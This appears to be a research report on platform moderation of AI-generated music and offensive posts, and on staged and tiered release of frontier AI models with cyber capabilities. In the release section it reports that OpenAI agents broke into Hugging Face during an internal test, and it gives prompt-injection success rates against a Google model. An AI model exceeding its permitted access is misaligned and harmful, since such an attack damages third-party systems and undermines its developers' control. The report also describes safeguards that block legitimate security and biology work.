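| Spotify | Allowed, but "AI Persona" artists and low-quality tracks get no recommendations, and the worst spam is deleted | Artists' disclosures and Spotify's own checks |
| Deezer | Labelled and not recommended, with deletion for fraud or six months without a stream | Software that analyses the audio |
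| Tidal | Banned from 9 December if wholly AI-generated | Detection technology |
| Bandcamp | Banned if wholly or substantially AI-generated | Bandcamp may act on suspicion |

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published the most detail about how it detects AI-generated music. Its software looks for artifacts that music generators leave in the audio. People usually cannot hear these artifacts, and they rarely occur in real recordings. Each generator leaves different ones, so the software can also identify which generator made a track. The software needs examples of a generator's output to detect it reliably, though Deezer reports progress on detecting music from unfamiliar generators.

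Deezer claims in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the software misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. If it receives as many human-made ones, those rates imply about 180 misses and fewer than nine false positives a day. This is far more accurate than most judgements about borderline speech could be, partly because a track's origin is a matter of fact, while people disagree about whether a joke is harmful. But the figures are for fully generated tracks, and a song with a human singer over a generated backing is harder to classify.

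Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Fully AI-generated music accounts for more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer attributes the low share of streams to the exclusion. The exclusion may be part of the reason, but there is no comparison group of AI-generated tracks that Deezer continued to recommend. Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, says that 96 percent of AI-generated songs get no plays, so many of the excluded tracks might have had no listeners anyway.

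Some AI-generated tracks do find listeners. Deezer (2026) checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October from other services, and nearly 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track. False positives could not explain much of this if the claimed error rate is right, because playlists containing 500 human-made songs would have only about a 5 percent chance of a false flag. The finding doesn't show how often people played the AI-generated tracks or whether they found them through recommendations.

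Excluding tracks from recommendations also does little against fraud. Streaming services typically pay artists from a shared pool according to their streams, so a fraudster can make money by uploading songs and playing them with bots, which don't need recommendations. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, and in July 2026 it said it would also delete the AI-generated tracks involved.

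Deezer's other new ground for deletion is six months without a stream. Such tracks already have no audience, so demoting them further would achieve nothing, but deleting them saves storage and reduces clutter in search results. Mass uploads cause some problems regardless of how many people encounter each item. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a similar problem at Steam, a video game store. Large numbers of AI-generated submissions slowed Steam's review process, and the store cancelled an upcoming festival of new games.

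Tidal moved from partial limits to a ban in less than five months. In June 2026 it said it would label wholly AI-generated music and pay no royalties on it, but would delete it only for impersonation or fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. By November such music made up 43 percent of deliveries to Tidal over the previous 90 days, and more than 60 percent on the worst day. Andersen said labelling the music and withholding royalties had not been enough. Giella reports that the ban will delete 29 million songs by the new year. If 96 percent of those songs have never been played, about 1.2 million have been played at least once.

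Those figures show that the earlier policy did not stop the uploads, but it may still have protected listeners. Tidal has not published how often people heard AI-generated music before and after the policy took effect. The policy had little time to discourage uploaders, who could still earn royalties from the same songs on other services.

Before the ban, Tidal's *AI Policy* limited action to wholly AI-generated music because of weaknesses in detection technology and the risk of false positives. The ban keeps that definition, but a musician flagged by mistake now loses their place on the service, where before they would have been labeled as AI and lost some royalties. Unless the detector has improved, the expected harm from its errors has gone up.

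Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, chose a ban from the start. Its January 2026 statement, reproduced in The Needle Drop's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*, says fans should be confident that humans made the music they find there. Demotion cannot give them that confidence, because a demoted track is still for sale. Bandcamp's rule is broader than Tidal's because it covers music that AI generated "in substantial part". Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* reports that Bandcamp may remove music on suspicion. Bandcamp therefore does not have to prove where each track came from, but it is more likely to mistakenly remove a human musician's work that sounds artificial.

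Spotify tags "slop" and spam, removes it from recommendations and deletes the most egregious spam, according to an executive (Tubefilter, 2026). Since August it has also given profiles of fully AI-generated artists an "AI Persona" badge and excluded their music from recommendations (Stereogum, 2026). The badge applies to the artist's profile, not to individual songs. Spotify told Fortune (2026) that musicians use AI in many different ways, but that it can more clearly determine whether a profile represents an actual human. Artists can disclose how they used AI in individual songs, but Spotify depends on their honesty.

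In October 2026 Spotify said it had taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations over the past year. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out that the company had not necessarily deleted them. Spotify also said it had deleted 75 million tracks. Giella describes these as AI tracks, but McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, calls them spam, a category that also includes duplicates and artificially short tracks. Neither total shows how much less AI-generated music Spotify's users now hear.

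### Video, books and images

YouTube relies more on limiting who can earn advertising revenue. It allows AI-generated videos and requires uploaders to disclose the use of AI, but in July 2026 it tightened its rules on which channels can earn this revenue. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026) lists three kinds of video that can make a channel lose this income if uploaded in bulk: low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated characters discuss sensitive subjects. Only the third kind depends on whether the uploader used AI. YouTube can assess the other two from the video itself, which avoids some of the difficulty of detecting AI but requires a judgement about quality.

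Demonetisation does not limit a video's reach, but it reduces the incentive to make more like it. It should work best on people who upload for advertising money, and hardly at all on those who want to spread propaganda or sell something of their own. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube had also terminated 16 channels outright by June 2026. They had 4.7 billion views combined, or about 290 million each on average, so some mass-produced video attracts a huge audience even if most AI-generated songs attract none. The company was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. Human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

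YouTube may soon extend the financial approach to music. Kotzer reported on 5 December, citing *Variety*, that the company planned to exclude AI-generated music from the royalties it pays out of premium subscriptions. The music could still earn ordinary advertising revenue if it met YouTube's originality requirement. YouTube had not announced the change.

A platform can cap uploads without having to detect which ones are AI-generated. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to three new books a day. Few human authors would reach that limit, but it allows one account to publish more than 1,000 books a year and does nothing about their quality.

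Some platforms leave part of the decision to users. In late 2025, Pinterest and TikTok introduced settings that let users see less AI-generated material. Deezer plans to go further by the end of 2026, with a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. In Deezer's latest survey, conducted by Ipsos, 41 percent of people who stream music wanted to filter out such tracks. A switch can satisfy them without affecting those who enjoy the music, but it protects only people who know about it and turn it on. In the same survey, 74 percent thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, so many of the people affected may see no reason to use it.

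## Does limiting reach change what people post?

Limiting reach can greatly reduce how many people see harmful content, but there is little evidence that it makes people post less of it. The two are easy to confuse because a platform that hides half of all insults can report far fewer views of insults even if its users write as many as before.

A reach limit could change posting in several ways. Authors whose insults get few replies may lose interest. Readers who see fewer insults may write fewer of their own, if rudeness is contagious. Authors may also take more care with their next post after the platform limits one, but only if someone tells them about the limit.

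### Two trials on Nextdoor

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, David Grüning and Matthew Katsaros report two trials that tested the effect on Nextdoor readers, who join with their real names and home addresses. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content by default for 50,000 randomly chosen members, while another 50,000 saw everything.

In the first trial, which enrolled Americans between August and October 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a classifier had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12 percent relative to the control group, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. Hiding comments had no significant effect on any of 11 other measures, including visits, reading and posting.

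The second trial began in November 2023 and removed the delay. Perspective, a Google classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. Nextdoor then kept anything that scored 0.70 or more out of the test group's newsfeeds and withheld notifications about such posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. The table shows averages per member for the 60 days before and after enrolment.

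| Measure | Control group, before and after | Test group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts viewed | 0.087, 0.085 | 0.082, 0.004 |
| Offensive comments viewed | 0.227, 0.237 | 0.224, 0.071 |
| Visits | 12.0, 12.2 | 11.9, 12.0 |
| Comments written | 0.462, 0.467 | 0.358, 0.354 |
| Offensive comments written | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.002, 0.002 |

Again, the filter did not detectably change how often people visited, how much they read or what they wrote. The only significant difference was in the average toxicity of the comments people viewed, which fell by 4.8 percent in the test group and 2.6 percent in the control group, as expected when toxic comments are hidden. The result is partly good news for platforms, because it suggests that hiding offensive content does not drive users away.

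The trials are weaker evidence about posting than their size suggests. Offensive posts made up only about one in 1,750 of the control group's post views in the second trial, so hiding them barely changed what most people read. In a subsample of 40,000 members, only 2,828 had seen any offensive content in the month before. Those members did not change their posting either, but the estimate for such a small group is less precise.

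Writing offensive comments was rarer still. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 2 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much members differ from one another. Based on the published figures, that is about 0.001 offensive comments per member, or roughly half the average, so the trial could easily have missed a drop of a quarter in the number written.

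Nextdoor also randomised viewers rather than authors. An offensive post stayed visible to everyone outside the test group, so its author lost very little of the audience. The author also heard nothing about the filter. The trials therefore tested whether people write fewer insults when they see fewer, but could not show whether authors give up when their own posts stop reaching people.

### Hiding and deleting comments on Facebook

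*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of Facebook, comes closer to answering that question. Horta Ribeiro, West and Cheng, who worked for Meta, analysed 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote that summer. A Facebook classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, and other users could see it only by changing a setting to show all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Authors who had recently broken the rules also could not post for a day.

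The researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't. If the deletion threshold were 0.90, comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 would be almost equally bad, but Facebook would normally delete only the second. A sudden difference at that threshold in what commenters did next would then probably be an effect of the deletion.

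In practice the threshold did not settle every case. Facebook might delete a comment below it after a user's report, or exempt one above it. The researchers corrected for this with a "fuzzy" version of the method:

effect of deletion = change in later violations at the threshold / change in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

Suppose the share of comments that Facebook deletes jumps from 20 to 70 percent at the threshold, and people whose comments fall just above it average 0.06 fewer violations in the following week than those whose comments fall just below it. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

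The table shows the main estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A violation here means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome | Effect of deleting a comment | Effect of hiding a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in threads with up to 20 comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | +0.02 (−0.10 to +0.14) |
| Later comments in those threads | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | +0.7 (−1.9 to +3.4) |
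| First-time offenders' violations, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | +0.01 (−0.01 to +0.03) |
| First-time offenders' comments, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to +0.3) |
| First-time offenders' violations, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | +0.03 (−0.01 to +0.07) |
| First-time offenders' comments, 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | −0.4 (−6.1 to +5.4) |

Among first-time offenders near the deletion threshold, deletion roughly halved violations and cut commenting by about a third over the next week. Those just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments that week. After four weeks, the estimated drop in commenting had shrunk, but the drop in violations had not. This suggests that deletion discouraged rule-breaking more than participation. Deletion had no detectable effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments, where any one comment matters less.

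Hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects throughout. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, since the hiding estimates come from much larger samples. Over seven days, the confidence interval for first-time offenders rules out a fall of more than about 0.01 violations, less than a tenth of deletion's estimated effect. The result also supports the assumption in Tessa and colleagues' simulation that demotion leaves posters' behaviour unchanged while removal improves it.

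Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments but hid comments without telling them, so the results don't show that deletion itself changes behaviour and hiding does not. Someone who doesn't know their comment was hidden can't learn from the hiding, and may not notice that the comment got fewer replies than usual. Grüning and Katsaros consider the warning the most straightforward explanation for the difference.

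The warning could even explain why other people in short threads, whom Facebook did not notify, committed 0.88 fewer violations after a deletion. An author who stops arguing after a warning leaves the others with less to respond to. They may also have behaved better because the comment was gone, but hiding it would have kept most of them from seeing it too.

The two measures also applied to different comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could estimate the effect of hiding only at the lower threshold, where comments were milder, and hiding might have a larger effect at a higher one. At the deletion threshold, they compared deletion with hiding, because Facebook already hid comments that scored slightly too low for deletion. To separate the effect of a notice from the effect of hiding or deletion, a platform would have to hide some comments with a notice and others without one, and do the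 same with deletions. Grüning and Katsaros recommend combining filters with feedback to the people who post, but they have not tested the combination.

### What happens when authors get an explanation?

Some evidence suggests that messages can change behaviour without any limit on reach. Katsaros had earlier worked on a large randomised trial at Twitter that asked people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. The prompt reduced offensive replies at the time and led people to write fewer offensive tweets later. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which explaining removals reduced later rule-breaking.

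The wording and the sender may matter too. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Reddit consists of forums run by volunteer moderators, who often post a public explanation when they remove something. The researchers estimated the probability of two reactions from users' later activity. Self-censorship meant an unusually large drop in posting, and resistance meant an unusually high rate of further removals. They counted the absence of both as compliance:

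P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

People complied most and self-censored least after explanations from bots. Average self-censorship was 8.5 percentage points higher after a message from a shared moderator-team account than after one from a bot, and 7.2 points higher after one from a moderator's personal account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally.

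Another possibility is that bots handle easier cases. More than half of their explanations were about account problems, such as an account being too new to post, and only about 0.5 percent were about harmful or illegal content, compared with 7 percent for moderator-team accounts. The gap between bots and humans persisted within each type of violation and was larger for harmful content, but cases of the same type can differ in seriousness.

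Compliance also varied with the kind of violation, averaging 88 percent after formatting mistakes and 77 percent after harmful or illegal content. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, especially for harmful content, and messages that explained causes with less. Explaining a rule helps someone who used the wrong title format more than someone who meant to post abuse.

These are associations in observational data. Every user in the study received an explanation, so it cannot show how much better explanations work than silence. Users who broke the rules again without getting caught also count as compliant in the study. The fairness argument for telling people about restrictions does not depend on these results.

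### Quarantines and bans on Reddit

Reddit has also limited the reach of whole forums by quarantining them. A quarantine keeps a forum out of search results and recommendations and shows a warning to anyone who tries to enter. According to *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020), Reddit wanted to keep people from seeing offensive material by accident, and hoped that members would moderate their own behaviour to avoid a ban.

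The study examined quarantines of r/TheRedPill, a men's forum known for misogyny, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The number of new users joining fell by 79.5 percent on r/TheRedPill and 58 percent on r/The_Donald. Existing members' use of misogynistic and racist language did not detectably change. The quarantines therefore achieved the first of Reddit's aims but apparently not the second.

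This complicates the idea that notice is what matters, because members of a quarantined forum can hardly miss the warning at its entrance. But they learn from it only that Reddit disapproves of the forum, whereas users could learn from Facebook's warnings which of their comments broke a rule. Members of a quarantined forum also still have their usual audience to approve of what they write.

Reddit later stopped most users from starting new discussions in r/The_Donald, and banned it in June 2020. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) found that this graduated series of measures greatly reduced the activity of problematic users, and that the posting restriction had stronger effects than the quarantine. However, toxicity rose, and users shared more polarised and less factual news.

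The best-known evidence on bans comes from 2015, when Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which published violent racism against Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compiled lists of hateful words characteristic of each forum. They matched each member with a user of related forums who had a similar account age, posting history and approval score, and compared how the two groups changed.

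Among people who stayed on Reddit, the gap in hateful word use between former members and the users they were matched with shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for r/CoonTown. With longer, less precise word lists, the reductions were 82 and 59 percent. The bans did not significantly reduce how much the former members who stayed posted. In the forums they moved to, the researchers found no significant increase in hateful words that they could attribute to the bans.

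These figures leave out people who stopped using their accounts, some of whom moved to other sites. About 21 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's members became inactive, compared with 10 percent of the matched users. If the most hateful members were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would look less hateful on average even if nobody had changed.

The large reductions are also partly mechanical. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that earlier studies included posts from the banned forums in their counts. Suppose someone uses 90 hateful words a month in a forum and 10 elsewhere on Reddit. If Reddit bans the forum and the person keeps using 10 elsewhere, the total falls by 90 percent. The fall still matters, because the person could have brought the other 90 words to a new forum, but it doesn't show that the person became more civil.

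To avoid this problem, Di Lizia and Shevchenko looked only at comments outside the banned forums. Reddit closed about 2,000 forums in June 2020 without suspending their users, and the researchers analysed more than 1.8 billion comments from that year. Former members of the banned forums used about 20 percent fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit after the ban. Most of the reduction remained when the researchers compared users within the same discussions, so a move to more polite forums cannot explain it. The most active former members also wrote more comments on the rest of Reddit than before.

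A 20 percent reduction is much smaller than 80 or 90 percent, but it is better evidence that a ban can change how people write. The researchers suggest that people had been carrying habits from the banned forums into other discussions. The reduction took about ten weeks to level off, which fits that explanation. But it was about the same for light and heavy users of the banned forums, and one would expect heavy users to change more. Counting slurs also misses hateful comments in coded or ordinary language.

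If the explanation is right, banning a forum breaks up the group that taught its members to write that way, while quarantining it mostly keeps newcomers out and leaves the group together.

### Replacing the feed with random posts

An experiment in India found that changing recommendations affected what people shared. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. From February to December 2023, the platform showed 2 million randomly selected users random posts instead of personalised recommendations, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi and focuses on toxic posts, particularly those attacking India's Muslim minority.

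Over the first month, users with random feeds viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts and shared 20 percent fewer. They also spent 35 percent less time on the platform, about four and a half hours instead of seven, so the change was expensive for a company that depends on advertising.

The result differs from Nextdoor's partly because the experiments measured different things. Users have to see a post before they can share it, so a feed with fewer toxic posts reduces the sharing of such posts even if nobody's preferences change. Nextdoor's experiment measured what people wrote themselves, and people can write something offensive without seeing an offensive post first. Most TipTop users do not create posts at all.

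Nextdoor also changed much less of the feed than TipTop did. It hid a tiny fraction of posts, while TipTop replaced everything its software had chosen for each user. Toxic posts made up about 8 percent of what TipTop's control group viewed, although Kalra counted a post as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.2, compared with Nextdoor's threshold of 0.70. TipTop's users also saw less of everything else they liked, which probably explains why they left sooner and Nextdoor's users did not.

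Kalra separates these influences by writing the number of toxic posts a person shares as a product:

toxic posts shared = (toxic share of posts viewed) × (posts shared) × (toxic share of posts shared / toxic share of posts viewed)

The first two terms fell because the random feed contained a smaller proportion of toxic posts and people shared fewer posts of every kind. The last term, which measures people's preference for sharing toxic posts, rose. The ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts viewed increased by 18 percent, which partly offset the benefit of the less toxic feed.

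The effects differed widely between users. The 20 percent of users whose earlier feeds had been most toxic viewed 49 percent fewer toxic posts than similar users in the control group and shared 34 percent fewer. They also told interviewers they were spending more time on other platforms. Among the 20 percent with the least toxic feeds, random selection raised the number of toxic posts viewed in a month from about 10 to 13, but these users did not share more of them.

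Existing preferences therefore seem to matter more than exposure, at least over this period. A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points. Like the Nextdoor trials, the experiment changed what viewers saw but barely reduced each author's audience, so it does not show whether people who make hateful posts would stop if far fewer users saw their posts.

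## How does releasing an AI model in stages and tiers work?

An AI developer can decide who gets a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas a platform usually limits a post after the author has published it. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and admits larger ones over time. In tiered access, it gives different groups different versions of a model, usually after checking who they are. In 2026 the largest American developers combined the two. They gave vetted security teams a powerful model first and later released it to the public with limits on risky requests.

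### What can the developer take back?

The table runs from the narrowest release to the widest. "Weights" is another word for a model's parameters.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use on its own servers | Access, further training and the decision to release |
| Vetted partners | Requests and answers, unless a partner has an exemption from data storage | Each partner's access |
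| Paying or verified users | Usually requests and answers, linked to a known customer | Accounts, tiers and features |
| The general public | Usually requests and answers, often from people it cannot identify | Public access, at the cost of disrupting many users |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Almost nothing | Only its plans for later versions |

Until the developer publishes the weights, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The developer can add a classifier, lower a usage cap or close an account, but it can't take back what users have already obtained. If a partner's employee uses the model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and sells it, ending the partner's access does not recall the exploit. Checking users before giving them access therefore matters more for a model that can write exploits than for one that can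 only write spam.

Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accepts that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without any malicious user, so safeguards have to be in place during development too. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

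### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release widely known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

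OpenAI released each size of GPT-2 as a download, so it could withhold the next size but could not recall those already released. It also did not fully control the timetable. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should keep a potentially dangerous model on their own systems and let people use it remotely, with controls on what they do with it and whether they can modify or copy it. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described six degrees of openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more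 outsiders study a system but gives the developer less control over its risks. Releases in 2026 complicate this scale because one model can be at several points on it at once.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company explained that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

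On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, among the participants.

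In the same June announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it was hard to make them both strong and precise. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It seems to have done this by accepting less precise safeguards. Fable 5 blocked security work that could help either attackers or defenders. Glasswing partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. The US government's order took both versions offline within days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

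Anthropic still sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the choice of tier makes little difference to most tasks of this kind.

In August, Anthropic added indirect access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans software. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs from the model but cannot send it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Claude Security customers cannot ask the model for an exploit, but this protection depends on them scanning only their own code, because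 an attacker could also use a detailed description of a flaw.

### Who can get the less restricted models?

Anthropic separately lets security professionals apply for reduced safeguards through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Until October 2026 they could get one level of access, which did not include Mythos. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
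|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main proof | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Evidence of a genuine security testing team | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
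| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can therefore apply for a class of model that only about 50 organisations had access to in April. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

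Much of this proves who an applicant is, which is easier to check than what the applicant intends. Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. To detect them, it normally requires participants to let it store their requests and the model's answers. Some organisations are exempt, which leaves less of a record to investigate if something goes wrong.

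The rules are also meant to keep outsiders from using an approved customer's account. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company withdraws its model from everyone because attackers could break into approved accounts. Anthropic requires organisations to confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which means users need more than a password to log in. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require a version that resists phishing and will forbid long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use the model. A thief could use a stolen long-lived key for months.

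Access for biologists has widened more slowly. In June Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards but without its biology and chemistry ones, according to i-SCOOP, a technology site. In August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists that it was developing with the US government. Fable still blocked professional biology questions, so most biologists had to use the weaker Opus models. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), but now accepts applications.

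OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, called the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a cybersecurity pilot in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI began with individual users and tied the riskier uses to their identity. It did so because a request to find vulnerabilities in some code might come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack, and the words alone do not show which. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

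In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests and could analyse software without its source code. OpenAI also added several levels of identity verification and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent*. Security Point Break (2026) reported that the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was in limited preview by June for defenders of critical infrastructure.

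OpenAI imposed tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under its rules, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

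In one expert-led test, OpenAI's Astra model built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *Path to Astra* gives no criteria for choosing the testers.

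A developer can also move users to a lower tier on its own initiative. Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company also acknowledged the cyber limits would block some defensive work by government agencies and businesses.

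### Google's two-week delay

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. More than 650 organisations took part, including governments, infrastructure operators and large technology companies (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google checks an applicant's background, security history and ethical record. Organisations must also restrict the model to their own security teams, track who uses it and not resell access (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*).

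On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that only Fairwind members and Google staff could use the model, and that they got a version without the cyber safeguards. Google said it was still strengthening protections against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development.

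Thirteen days later, Google made Argon available to developers and businesses through its programming interface and to subscribers of its paid AI plans. It also expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google reported that outside testers got the model to help with less than 1 percent of the biological subtasks they tried. Attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 0.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. Neither figure measures how well the public version resists open requests for help with a cyberattack, a risk that was one of the reasons for the delay.

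### Why open weights leave only one chance

All these programmes depend on the developer or its partners running the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot enforce such checks or recall the model, so it can only limit dangerous capabilities before release.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). It was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

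Removing such material has a limited effect because hacking also draws on general programming skill. Attackers can also retry after a failure, so a lower success rate may delay an attack without preventing it.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough data and computing power can try to restore skills that were removed during training. Removing skills also affects both defenders and attackers, whereas tiered access lets Anthropic give a verified security team more help than it gives the public.

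### Has the delay helped defenders?

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing. By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 such flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were of at least high severity. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 flaws of at least high severity.

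Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic said it expected many more repairs because it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public.

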